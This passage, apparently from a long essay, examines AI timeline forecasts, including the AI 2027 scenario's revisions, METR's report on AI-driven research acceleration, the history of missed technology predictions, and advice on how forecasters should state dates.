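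Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

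Anthropic may have had reasons to prefer either result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress could attract investors. But Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it had also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI was making two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of METR's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission for access.

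The 80% estimate is also open to dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration and 1.7 is too high. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later became less comfortable with that position.

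Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from AI that can automate AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything. People who expect AGI to arrive late often argue that this step will require data from many other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection applies to the forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028, but not to the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

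Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work contradict the forecasts. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* were more than a hundred times as long. Naam accepts that *AI 2027* allowed for a gap between test results and real work. A hundredfold gap is also only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

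Naam's evidence about growth is more damaging. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than in the scenario. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. These findings don't directly contradict METR's, because the two companies may be progressing differently, and AI that handles only short tasks could still save researchers time. But they make it harder to extend one company's result to the whole industry. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

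Others accepted much of METR's report without accepting the new date. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were overreacting and thought others were only now making changes they should have made months before. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considered the report strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

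### Three sources of confusion

The title is the simplest explanation for why people believed the authors were certain about 2027. It gives a year with no probability, and people who knew little else about the scenario could attach that year to any event in it. The title also made "postponed" seem like a natural word for a change in someone's median forecast.

Anyone who read the launch post or the footnote could learn that the forecasters' medians were later than 2027. But readers who wanted to know how far the forecasts had moved by January 2026 needed the old medians and the new mode, and neither was easy to find. There was also no statement about slowdowns, so even careful readers could not have known which question the forecasters were answering.

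The reporters were responsible for attributing Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo, because the website identified them as Lifland's, and for implying certainty when the authors had repeatedly said they were unsure. They also mistakenly compared a mode with a median, but the authors had made that mistake easy to make.

The November update could cause similar confusion. Its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests that the authors have returned to their original forecast. In April 2025, 2027 was roughly their most likely year for AGI. In November 2026, they thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided that nobody slowed AI down. Readers who compare only the years will miss that the milestone, statistic and condition have changed.

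### What 2027 can still decide

At the end of November 2026, it was too early to judge the scenario's date because 2027 had not begun. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will count against the November forecast more than a missed modal year would, because the forecasters thought one was more likely than not to arrive by the end of that year.

Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has built a Superhuman AI Researcher. The milestone depends on which researchers a company would rather keep in a hypothetical choice, and the best evidence will be inside companies that have reasons not to publish it. A company might announce that it has reached the milestone when sceptics disagree, or reach it and keep quiet.

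The condition about a slowdown could also make it unclear whether the forecast was right. During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies slow down substantially and 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met. If the companies slow down only a little, people will disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial", because the headline forecast gives no measurable threshold for the word.

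## Past failures as arguments about technology timelines

Many critics saw the changing dates of AI 2027 as the latest episode in a long history. Computer scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early dates all passed without a machine that most people would accept as human-level. Some people conclude only that they should discount the next date, while others conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The forecasters' original wording matters because popular retellings often leave out a condition or a second date.

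### The famous misses

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". He gave no probability. In 1985 no machine came close, and slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the error, because Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do.

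Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also forecast in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after about four times as long as they had forecast.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. This is his best-known forecast, but he later said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him. Whether or not he was misquoted, Minsky had already predicted in a 1967 book that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

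Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, said at a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. People who quote him usually omit the longer estimate, but ten years have now passed and hospitals still employ many radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

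Elon Musk has a longer record, because he gives a new date when an old one passes. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. His dates for AGI, by contrast, have moved earlier. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2029, and in 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or at least within two years.

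### When sceptics expected too little

The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Some people retell this as Rutherford declaring chain reactions impossible, which goes beyond what he said.

Sceptics have misjudged AI too. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest, in 2016. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for paid forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by mid-2022, but the best system reached 50%.

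Large panels have also moved their dates earlier. In the surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Neither year has arrived, so the change doesn't prove that the older date was wrong. But the median moved thirteen years earlier, when a year without such machines should have pushed it slightly later.

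A forecast of "not soon" is harder to prove wrong than a forecast of "soon" because it seldom includes a year. Coulom's guess became a famous miss only because he gave a number. A sceptic who says that human-level AI is "nowhere near" can keep saying so without being proved wrong until it arrives.

### Collections of old predictions

Anecdotes from both sides can't establish who misses more often, so some researchers have tried to gather every forecast they could find. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range and the date for a 50% chance if the forecaster had given one.

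Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than amateurs, and that current forecasts looked just like the failed ones.

Only 12 of the 55 predictions tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This contradicts the popular joke that AI researchers predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death.

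The comparison between experts and amateurs was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which doesn't show whether the predictor was an expert, since an expert can use a model and an amateur can quote an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and amateurs, and Darrach, the journalist who had quoted Minsky, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with better categories.

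| Who made the prediction | Said 10 to 25 years | Said more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the table can't show which was right, and some groups are very small. People who work on AGI presumably chose the subject partly because they thought it could succeed soon. Other AI researchers know much of the same science and gave later dates.

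A second reanalysis, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removed duplicates, surveys and predictions about other things, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies forecasts of AI.) The median prediction put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. Later forecasts show little trend, and people writing before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead.

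This collection can't show that forecasts of AI always fail. The median forecast, as Armstrong and Sotala interpret the statements, was for 2030, so about half of the predictions are still open. The resemblance between failed and current forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems that the current ones will fail. If someone in 1970 and someone in 2010 both said AI was twenty years away, at least one of them was wrong, but not necessarily both.

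In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected predictions of climate catastrophe. They found 79 going back to 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed, all without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

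The summary says that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out", because the average was 22 years for forecasts made before 2000 and 21 for later ones. But only 11 of the forecasts were made before 2000, so the predicted dates in at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have passed by the end of 2020. Most of the later forecasters had therefore named dates less than 21 years away, and a few very distant dates must have raised the average.

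Some entries also raise the problem of resolution criteria. The summary describes Prince Charles as repeatedly warning of irretrievable collapse unless people acted by a certain date. That date was the deadline for acting, not the date of the collapse, so if it passes without action, nobody can tell until much later whether he was wrong about how much time was left.

### How a forecast gets on the list

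Any list of old predictions depends on who chose to speak and whom others chose to quote. Suppose 100 researchers are asked when a technology will arrive. Ten say within twenty years, and ninety say it will take longer. Newspapers print eight of the ten early forecasts, because they are exciting, and four of the ninety late ones. If the technology hasn't arrived after twenty years, a historian will find eight failures in twelve forecasts and conclude that the field was badly wrong, although 90% of the researchers were right.

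Something like this seems to have happened with early AI. A survey from the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the six early predictions in AI Impacts' collection, and most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted the entire survey as one prediction. AI Impacts also compared later surveys with public statements by similar people. The surveys tended to give dates something like a decade later, though the categories were rough. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two plausible reasons for a bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

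Rode and Fischbeck found a similar selection effect in climate forecasts. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty about the date had fewer search results. People who remember only the most visible forecasts will therefore remember an unusually overconfident sample.

The record of failures is also skewed, because only forecasts that were too early can have been proven wrong so far. Once a computer wins at chess or Go, people stop counting that milestone as part of the problem, and the forecasters who expected it get little credit. Rode and Fischbeck make the related point that people can observe only failed predictions of the end of the world.

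### The forecaster who has missed before

Even a fairly chosen record doesn't settle what a reader should conclude from it. The simplest argument is about one person, for example that Musk was wrong about robotaxis, so nobody should rely on his date for AGI. There is a good case for this argument, because outsiders can rarely check an expert's reasoning but can check his record. Armstrong and Sotala list a good track record among the few objective signs of a reliable forecaster. Announcing "next year" several times in a row, with little sign of having learned from the earlier failures, is stronger evidence of unreliability than a single miss, which may be bad luck.

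How much a missed forecast should count depends on how confident the forecaster was, as the Bayes calculation showed earlier, and on how similar its subject is to that of the forecast being judged. Musk's robotaxi dates were promises about his own company's products, and he had commercial reasons to sound optimistic. He also runs an AI company, so the comparison with his AGI dates is fair. Hinton's error about radiologists is a less reliable guide to his views on AI capabilities, because he knew a great deal about whether neural networks could learn to read images but little about much of the rest of a radiologist's job.

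A date can still be useful after a reader discounts it. If a forecaster's past projects have taken four times as long as he said, and he now says "three years", a reader could correct this to twelve, which is still soon enough to affect a decision about a career or a power station. The correction may be too small, because it uses only finished projects. Those that are still late will raise the ratio if they ever finish.

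If the forecaster is so unreliable that his date carries no information, readers should believe whatever they would have believed without him, rather than the opposite of what he predicts. Someone who thought AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 before hearing from Musk should still think so after deciding to ignore him.

### The field that always misses

A stronger argument uses the record of the whole field, so it doesn't depend on showing that any individual is foolish. Its advocates can point out that forecasting AI has nearly every feature that makes expert judgment unreliable. According to Armstrong and Sotala, the task is unique, experts disagree about it, and they get no feedback on whether their guesses were right. In their data, predicted dates for AI were commonly fifty years apart. They add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when a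 new idea will come, and nobody knows how many new ideas AI still needs.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes a follow-up paper that examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, and again found that experts were generally overconfident. On this view, people who forecast AGI today have no better judgment than their predecessors, even though they have better computers.

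A poor forecasting record is a reason for more uncertainty, which can make an early date more likely. Suppose a sceptic holds a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years and a spread (σ) of 0.5. She gives the technology a 1.4% chance of arriving within ten years. If the field's record persuades her that nobody can forecast this well, herself included, she should widen her distribution. With a spread of 1 and the same median, the chance within ten years is 14%. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any date for AI, rather than assuming a late one.

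The argument also depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases that someone treats as comparable. If the class contains only dates for human-level AI, every forecast that has come due has failed. If it contains all AI milestones, the record is mixed, since the chess milestone came thirty years later than predicted and the Go milestone about eight years earlier. Nobody has a neutral way to choose between these classes. The narrower one looks more relevant, but it can't contain a successful forecast until human-level AI exists.

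The argument is also weak because the failures weren't independent. Simon, Newell and Minsky knew each other, worked on similar programs and all assumed that methods that solved puzzles would soon solve everything else. The six early forecasts in AI Impacts' collection may therefore be little more than one shared mistake. Today's forecasters rely on different evidence, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete, but many of their dates also depend on a few shared trends.

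The historical record can be turned into a rough forecast of its own. Suppose someone knows only that AI research has gone *n* years without reaching its goal, and at the beginning considered every possible yearly chance of success equally likely. The chance of success in the next *m* years is then

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Counting from the Dartmouth conference in 1956, *n* is 70 at the end of 2026. The chance of human-level AI in the following ten years is 10/81, or about 12%, which is well above zero despite seventy failures. The calculation ignores everything anyone has learned about AI. Its starting assumption is also open to dispute, because nobody in 1956 had good reason to give success in the first year an even chance.

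People who expect another missed prediction each year will be wrong only in the year the technology arrives. Their record will be excellent, but their rule can't help anyone decide whether this year is different, just as giving the average chance of rain every day can't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

### Coffee, climate and the end of the world

Some critics widen the comparison to all warnings of disaster. In September 2026, President Trump called the concern about AI a hoax and likened it to the "Global Warming Scam", in which, he said, everyone was supposed to die of extreme heat. The Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) quotes him and responds that deaths from heat are still rising.

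Scott Alexander criticized this way of arguing in Astral Codex Ten in 2024, a year before he helped write AI 2027. His example was a social media thread about people who had once feared coffee, which suggested that AI would prove harmless as coffee had. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to arguing that because someone once wrongly said halibut are not fish, AI must be a fish.

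He then looked for a version of the argument that worked. The example could be meant to show that worried people can be wrong, but that refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain. It could be meant to remind readers of many other false alarms. In that case they should also remember the dangers people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and the critic would have to show that false alarms are more common. Or it could be one small piece of evidence among many, but an example is almost no evidence if the person who chose it was looking for examples on one side.

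Alexander noticed that he had once liked a similar argument, the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell often tells to warn people against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. The story is as selective as the one about coffee, since physicists have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible. In a footnote, Alexander adds that the coffee example is wrong, because kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise revolutions.

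His essay deals well with people who cite a single example, but critics have better arguments. Rode and Fischbeck collected 48 catastrophes that were predicted for particular dates and did not happen, so a reader who knows nothing else about the next such forecast has good reason to doubt it. Critics can also cite GPT-2, an early text generator whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who issue warnings like these get attention and seldom face consequences for being wrong, even though the precautions burden everyone else.

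In an interview quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, described the people who expect AI to end humanity as a "doomsday cult" that has been predicting this since the early 2000s. His argument is that if they believed this before there was any relevant evidence, present-day AI systems can't be the reason they believe it. That is a fair reason not to treat their conviction as evidence, but a warning made in advance can still be right. The way to find out is to compare their predictions with what AI systems now do.

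Even taken at face value, the record of climate forecasts doesn't justify ignoring warnings. By the formula above, after 48 failures in a row, the next forecast would still have a 2% chance of coming true. Many people would pay to avoid a 2% chance of a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house, though a sceptic would call that figure generous because the formula never gives zero. The 48 forecasts also weren't independent, and they concerned a different danger.

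People sometimes avert a disaster by acting on the warnings. Before January 1, 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing software that stored years as two digits, and the date passed with few problems. People still disagree about how many problems there would have been without the repairs. Calling the warnings a false alarm or a success therefore requires an assumption about whether the repairs were necessary.

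The record justifies distrust of warnings that give a definite date for a total catastrophe and mention no uncertainty. It provides much less reason to dismiss someone who gives a probability and explains how the harm would happen. The GPT-2 case falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI described a possible misuse and took a precaution but did not predict a disaster.

### What a passed date refutes

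Whether a missed date refutes the danger itself, which is the boldest argument drawn from past failures, depends on which part of the forecast failed. A forecaster who names a year for dangerous AI usually makes several claims: that progress will continue at a certain pace, that it will lead to a certain capability, and that people will then lose control of the AI. If the year passes without dangerous AI, that counts directly only against the claim about pace.

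In chess, Simon and Newell were wrong about the date but right that a computer would become champion. They were also partly wrong about the method, because they hoped to imitate the way people think, while Deep Blue relied much more on searching millions of positions a second. Still, concluding in 1968 that computers would never win would have been a larger mistake than theirs.

Rode and Fischbeck make the same distinction about the climate. Scientists may be right that the sea will rise even if an activist is wrong that it will submerge a city by a certain year, because people build defences or move. An activist who combines the two claims for dramatic effect risks discrediting the sound one when the other fails. Rode advises earning trust with small predictions before asking people to believe big ones.

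Critics reply, with good reason, that if years without the predicted event never count against the claim that "it will happen eventually", no evidence can. Tetlock found that experts who fall back on "right, but early" are often protecting themselves. A claim with no date is also a poor guide to action, because governments have to choose which dangers to address first, and one that might arrive at any time in the next two centuries can reasonably wait behind one that is due this decade.

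Forecasters can best answer this by saying beforehand which observations would count against the mechanism they expect. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate programming, which would speed up AI research and so produce superintelligence. If AI has not automated programming by the predicted date, only her timing was wrong. But if programmers have used fully capable AI for three years and research is no faster, she was wrong about the mechanism too. She should then become much less worried, however many years remain in her 80% interval.

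A delay also matters even when the danger is real, because it gives people more time to prepare and weakens the case for any measure that makes sense only if the technology is about to arrive. Someone who gave up a pension because she expected AGI in 2027 should reconsider when her median forecast moves to 2035, whatever she thinks of the risk.

### The argument in the White House

American policymakers used several of these arguments in 2025 and 2026. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released its model GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main message to be that a single dominant AI now looked unlikely. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post and agreed with it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

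Sacks based his argument on how AI had developed rather than on a missed date. He said the pessimists had expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and each model had its own strengths. He added that people still had to set the models' goals and check their work, and that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He also said twice that the situation could change. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had called loss of control a legitimate worry in May 2025 but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

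This argument was better than most because it was based on testing a mechanism, but the test came too early. In the scenarios that worried people, the leader pulls ahead only after AI has taken over most of the research, and nobody claimed that this had happened by August 2025. Pessimists and optimists both expected several companies to be close together until AI took over the research, so close competition was evidence only against people who had expected one company to break away sooner.

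After GPT-5 came out, Sriram Krishnan, the White House policy adviser who had been angry about AI 2027, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". He didn't say how soon he meant by "imminent". A disappointing model from the best-known company was reasonable evidence against AGI within a few months, but it could prove very little about AGI within five years. Even Gary Marcus, who thought GPT-5 had undermined the case for AGI by 2027, put AGI only about eight to fifteen years away. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would conclude that AI was slowing down, although measured progress was still rapid.

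The administration's behaviour changed within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #166* reports that by April 2026 the White House was blocking Anthropic's plan to offer its model Claude Mythos to about 120 companies instead of 50, partly for fear that the government would not get enough use of it. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports that the ability of Mythos and other models to find security flaws alarmed senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, and led some in the administration to reconsider the approach Krishnan had promoted.

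In June, Trump signed an order that gave the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before their release. An earlier version had asked for 90 days, and Sacks, who had left his post but still had influence, had persuaded Trump to delay the order. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary testing for cybersecurity. Krishnan announced the same month that he was leaving but gave no reason, so his departure is not evidence that he or anyone else thought he had been wrong.

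None of this shows that AGI was imminent in August 2025, because officials were reacting to what AI could already do to computer networks, and that danger doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If Krishnan meant that AGI would not arrive within a year, he was right by most definitions, but he was wrong to call the question settled. Fifteen months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI 2027 forecasters gave AGI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. They may be wrong too, but odds that high from serious forecasters suggest that GPT-5 had not settled the question.

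Sacks's description of the competition has held up better. Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic's best public model for the first time since late 2025, so Anthropic had led for some months and then lost its lead. But companies can stay close together while all of them speed up. If METR's tentative conclusion is right and AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, part of the mechanism Sacks had dismissed was operating, even though it had not produced the runaway leader he looked for.

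Sacks still thought people were exaggerating. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that companies could manage the risks. By November he was also warning that Democrats would use AI laws to build a surveillance state. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports him saying it would be far more powerful than earlier attempts at censorship "because we're talking about superintelligence here", but he gave no date for superintelligence.

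## Recommendations for publishing a date

Forecasters who know how badly naming a year can turn out still disagree about what to publish. Some would never name one, while others think it is worth the risk because people notice a year and can check it later. Others would rather give a probability for a fixed date or say which developments have to come first.

### Ord's case for a broad range

In Forethought, Ord advises against giving any single number, partly to protect reputations. If a named year passes without the predicted event, he expects people to dismiss whoever mentioned it, and perhaps that person's whole community. He thinks some of this will happen in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* and so many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

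Following this advice can produce an interval so wide that few people can plan around it, as his own forecast does. The forecast is for *transformative AI*, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

For people who don't think in statistics, Ord has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is easy to remember, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%, so nobody can check whether the forecast is well calibrated. A sentence with his own figures would be about as long: "There is about a one in five chance in the next five years, and an even chance by 2038."

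A broad range also lets listeners pick the part they like. Ord worries that government ministers will do this, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that possible too. Unlike the mayor, a minister who hears only "between 3 and 100 years" doesn't know how likely the early dates are.

### The case for naming one year

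Lifland has defended using the most likely year, as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the distribution and the forecaster is open about what the year represents. This range excludes very little. The bridge engineer could name any year from 2028 to 2033, and the mode of the lognormal example also qualifies, at the 16th percentile. A lognormal mode falls outside the range only if σ is above about 1.04.

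Readers therefore depend almost entirely on the label to avoid misreading the date, and *AI 2027* put that label in a footnote. Lifland has also conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

He told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and reaches a wider audience. The team also learned from writing one, because they spent a while looking for a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took more than a few months, and couldn't find one whose politics seemed realistic. These benefits come mostly from the detail, and a story set in "Year 1" and "Year 2" would have forced many of the same choices.

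The team included a happier ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. But AI takes over AI research in 2027 in both endings, so the second ending showed readers the team's uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date.

Readers can check a forecast only if it includes dates. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a dated scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone who missed the publication date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. OpenAI later hired him, and the post's accuracy helped make *AI 2027* credible. This is one success, and people remember it because it succeeded, but nobody could have recognised it without the dates.

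Some people defend early dates as warnings. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from 2025, one reader argued that early arrival deserves extra coverage because that is the case in which people have to act now. He also expected many people to conclude that forecasters had confidently predicted short timelines, and to hold it against them later. Another reader replied that early dates spread because they are exciting, and that the extra attention they get is unlikely to match what good strategy calls for. That seems right. A forecast such as "one in four by 2028" is alarming enough to warn people about early arrival.

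The reader who defended early dates also offered to help write similar scenarios with later dates. Several scenarios would show the spread of possible dates better than one, but readers may mistake the middle scenario for the forecast, as Goodhart warned about the Bank of England's scenarios.

The AI Futures Project has since put another year in a title. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. Someone who has seen only the two titles could still think the team has moved its forecast by thirteen years.

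### Fixed dates and earlier signs

Giving the probability for a fixed date makes revisions easier to interpret. In the comments on the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a reader asked why Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 when new AI models were so impressive. The reader had also noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%. On its own, the change in the most likely year would have suggested a delay of a year, but he had hardly changed his mind. A reader of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for a chart of how the whole distributions had changed over time, which would prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

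A probability for one fixed date is rarely enough, because it doesn't tell people when to expect the event. The forecaster also has to choose the dates, and surveys of AI researchers found that asking about fixed years leads to later forecasts. The road-salting game suggests that people can use a probability such as 10%, despite the objection that they treat it as either zero or a certainty. However, its players had 120 days of practice.

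Another option is to tie the forecast to an earlier sign, as in "superintelligence will come about a year after AI automates programming". If programming takes longer to automate than expected, the forecast isn't wrong, and people know what to watch for. But the sign has to be measurable.

Estimates of coding uplift show how hard this is. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, but according to Lifland and colleagues he took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The lower figure came from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, an internal Anthropic survey in April had produced an average of 4.

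In Kokotajlo's simple formula, replacing the 2 with 4 moves the Automated Coder from May 2028 to autumn 2027, and replacing it with 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Kwa warns in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that a single uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can also move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter controls how sharply the growth of time horizons accelerates. He adds that it is unclear whether a three-year time horizon would mean that the AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone. No existing test task distinguishes the two.

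### How Greenblatt made a loose prediction checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to restate this forecast so that it could be proved wrong.

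He inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do virtually all the remote research work at any one company in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, because there might not be enough computing power

If AI obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as clearly false. The deadline is generous, since he thinks "early 2027" naturally means the first four months. His rule is less clear about partial success. If AI can run AI research by July but can't do most office jobs, Anthropic and its critics could still argue about who was right.

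Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. One of its documents said "we expect", while another said only that such systems "could emerge" by then. He assumed a probability of about 50%, so a miss alone would show little. In February 2025, Amodei wrote that AI would reach this level "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted in Forethought). If it doesn't, that miss will count against him far more heavily.

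Greenblatt wanted evidence before July 2027, so he worked out what should happen along the way if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches a similar level of ability in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had put it in June 2025, 27 months before September 2027. March 2027 was 17 months away, so he compressed the scenario's schedule to about 60% of its length.

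| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work for an engineer |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's March 2026 row. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%, mainly because it would require far faster progress than existing trends. In the comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said he expected time horizons to double about every five and a half months, but the table's schedule required a doubling in less than a month.

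A reader checked the 6% with the formula applied earlier to seventy years of AI research. METR's trend had held for six years, so the chance of a break in the next two was 2/9, or about 22%. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of a sudden acceleration was about 11%. Not every acceleration would be large enough to produce powerful AI, so 6% looked reasonable. But the 6% dates from before 2026. The trend sped up that year and METR published its report on Anthropic, so Greenblatt could sensibly give a higher figure now.

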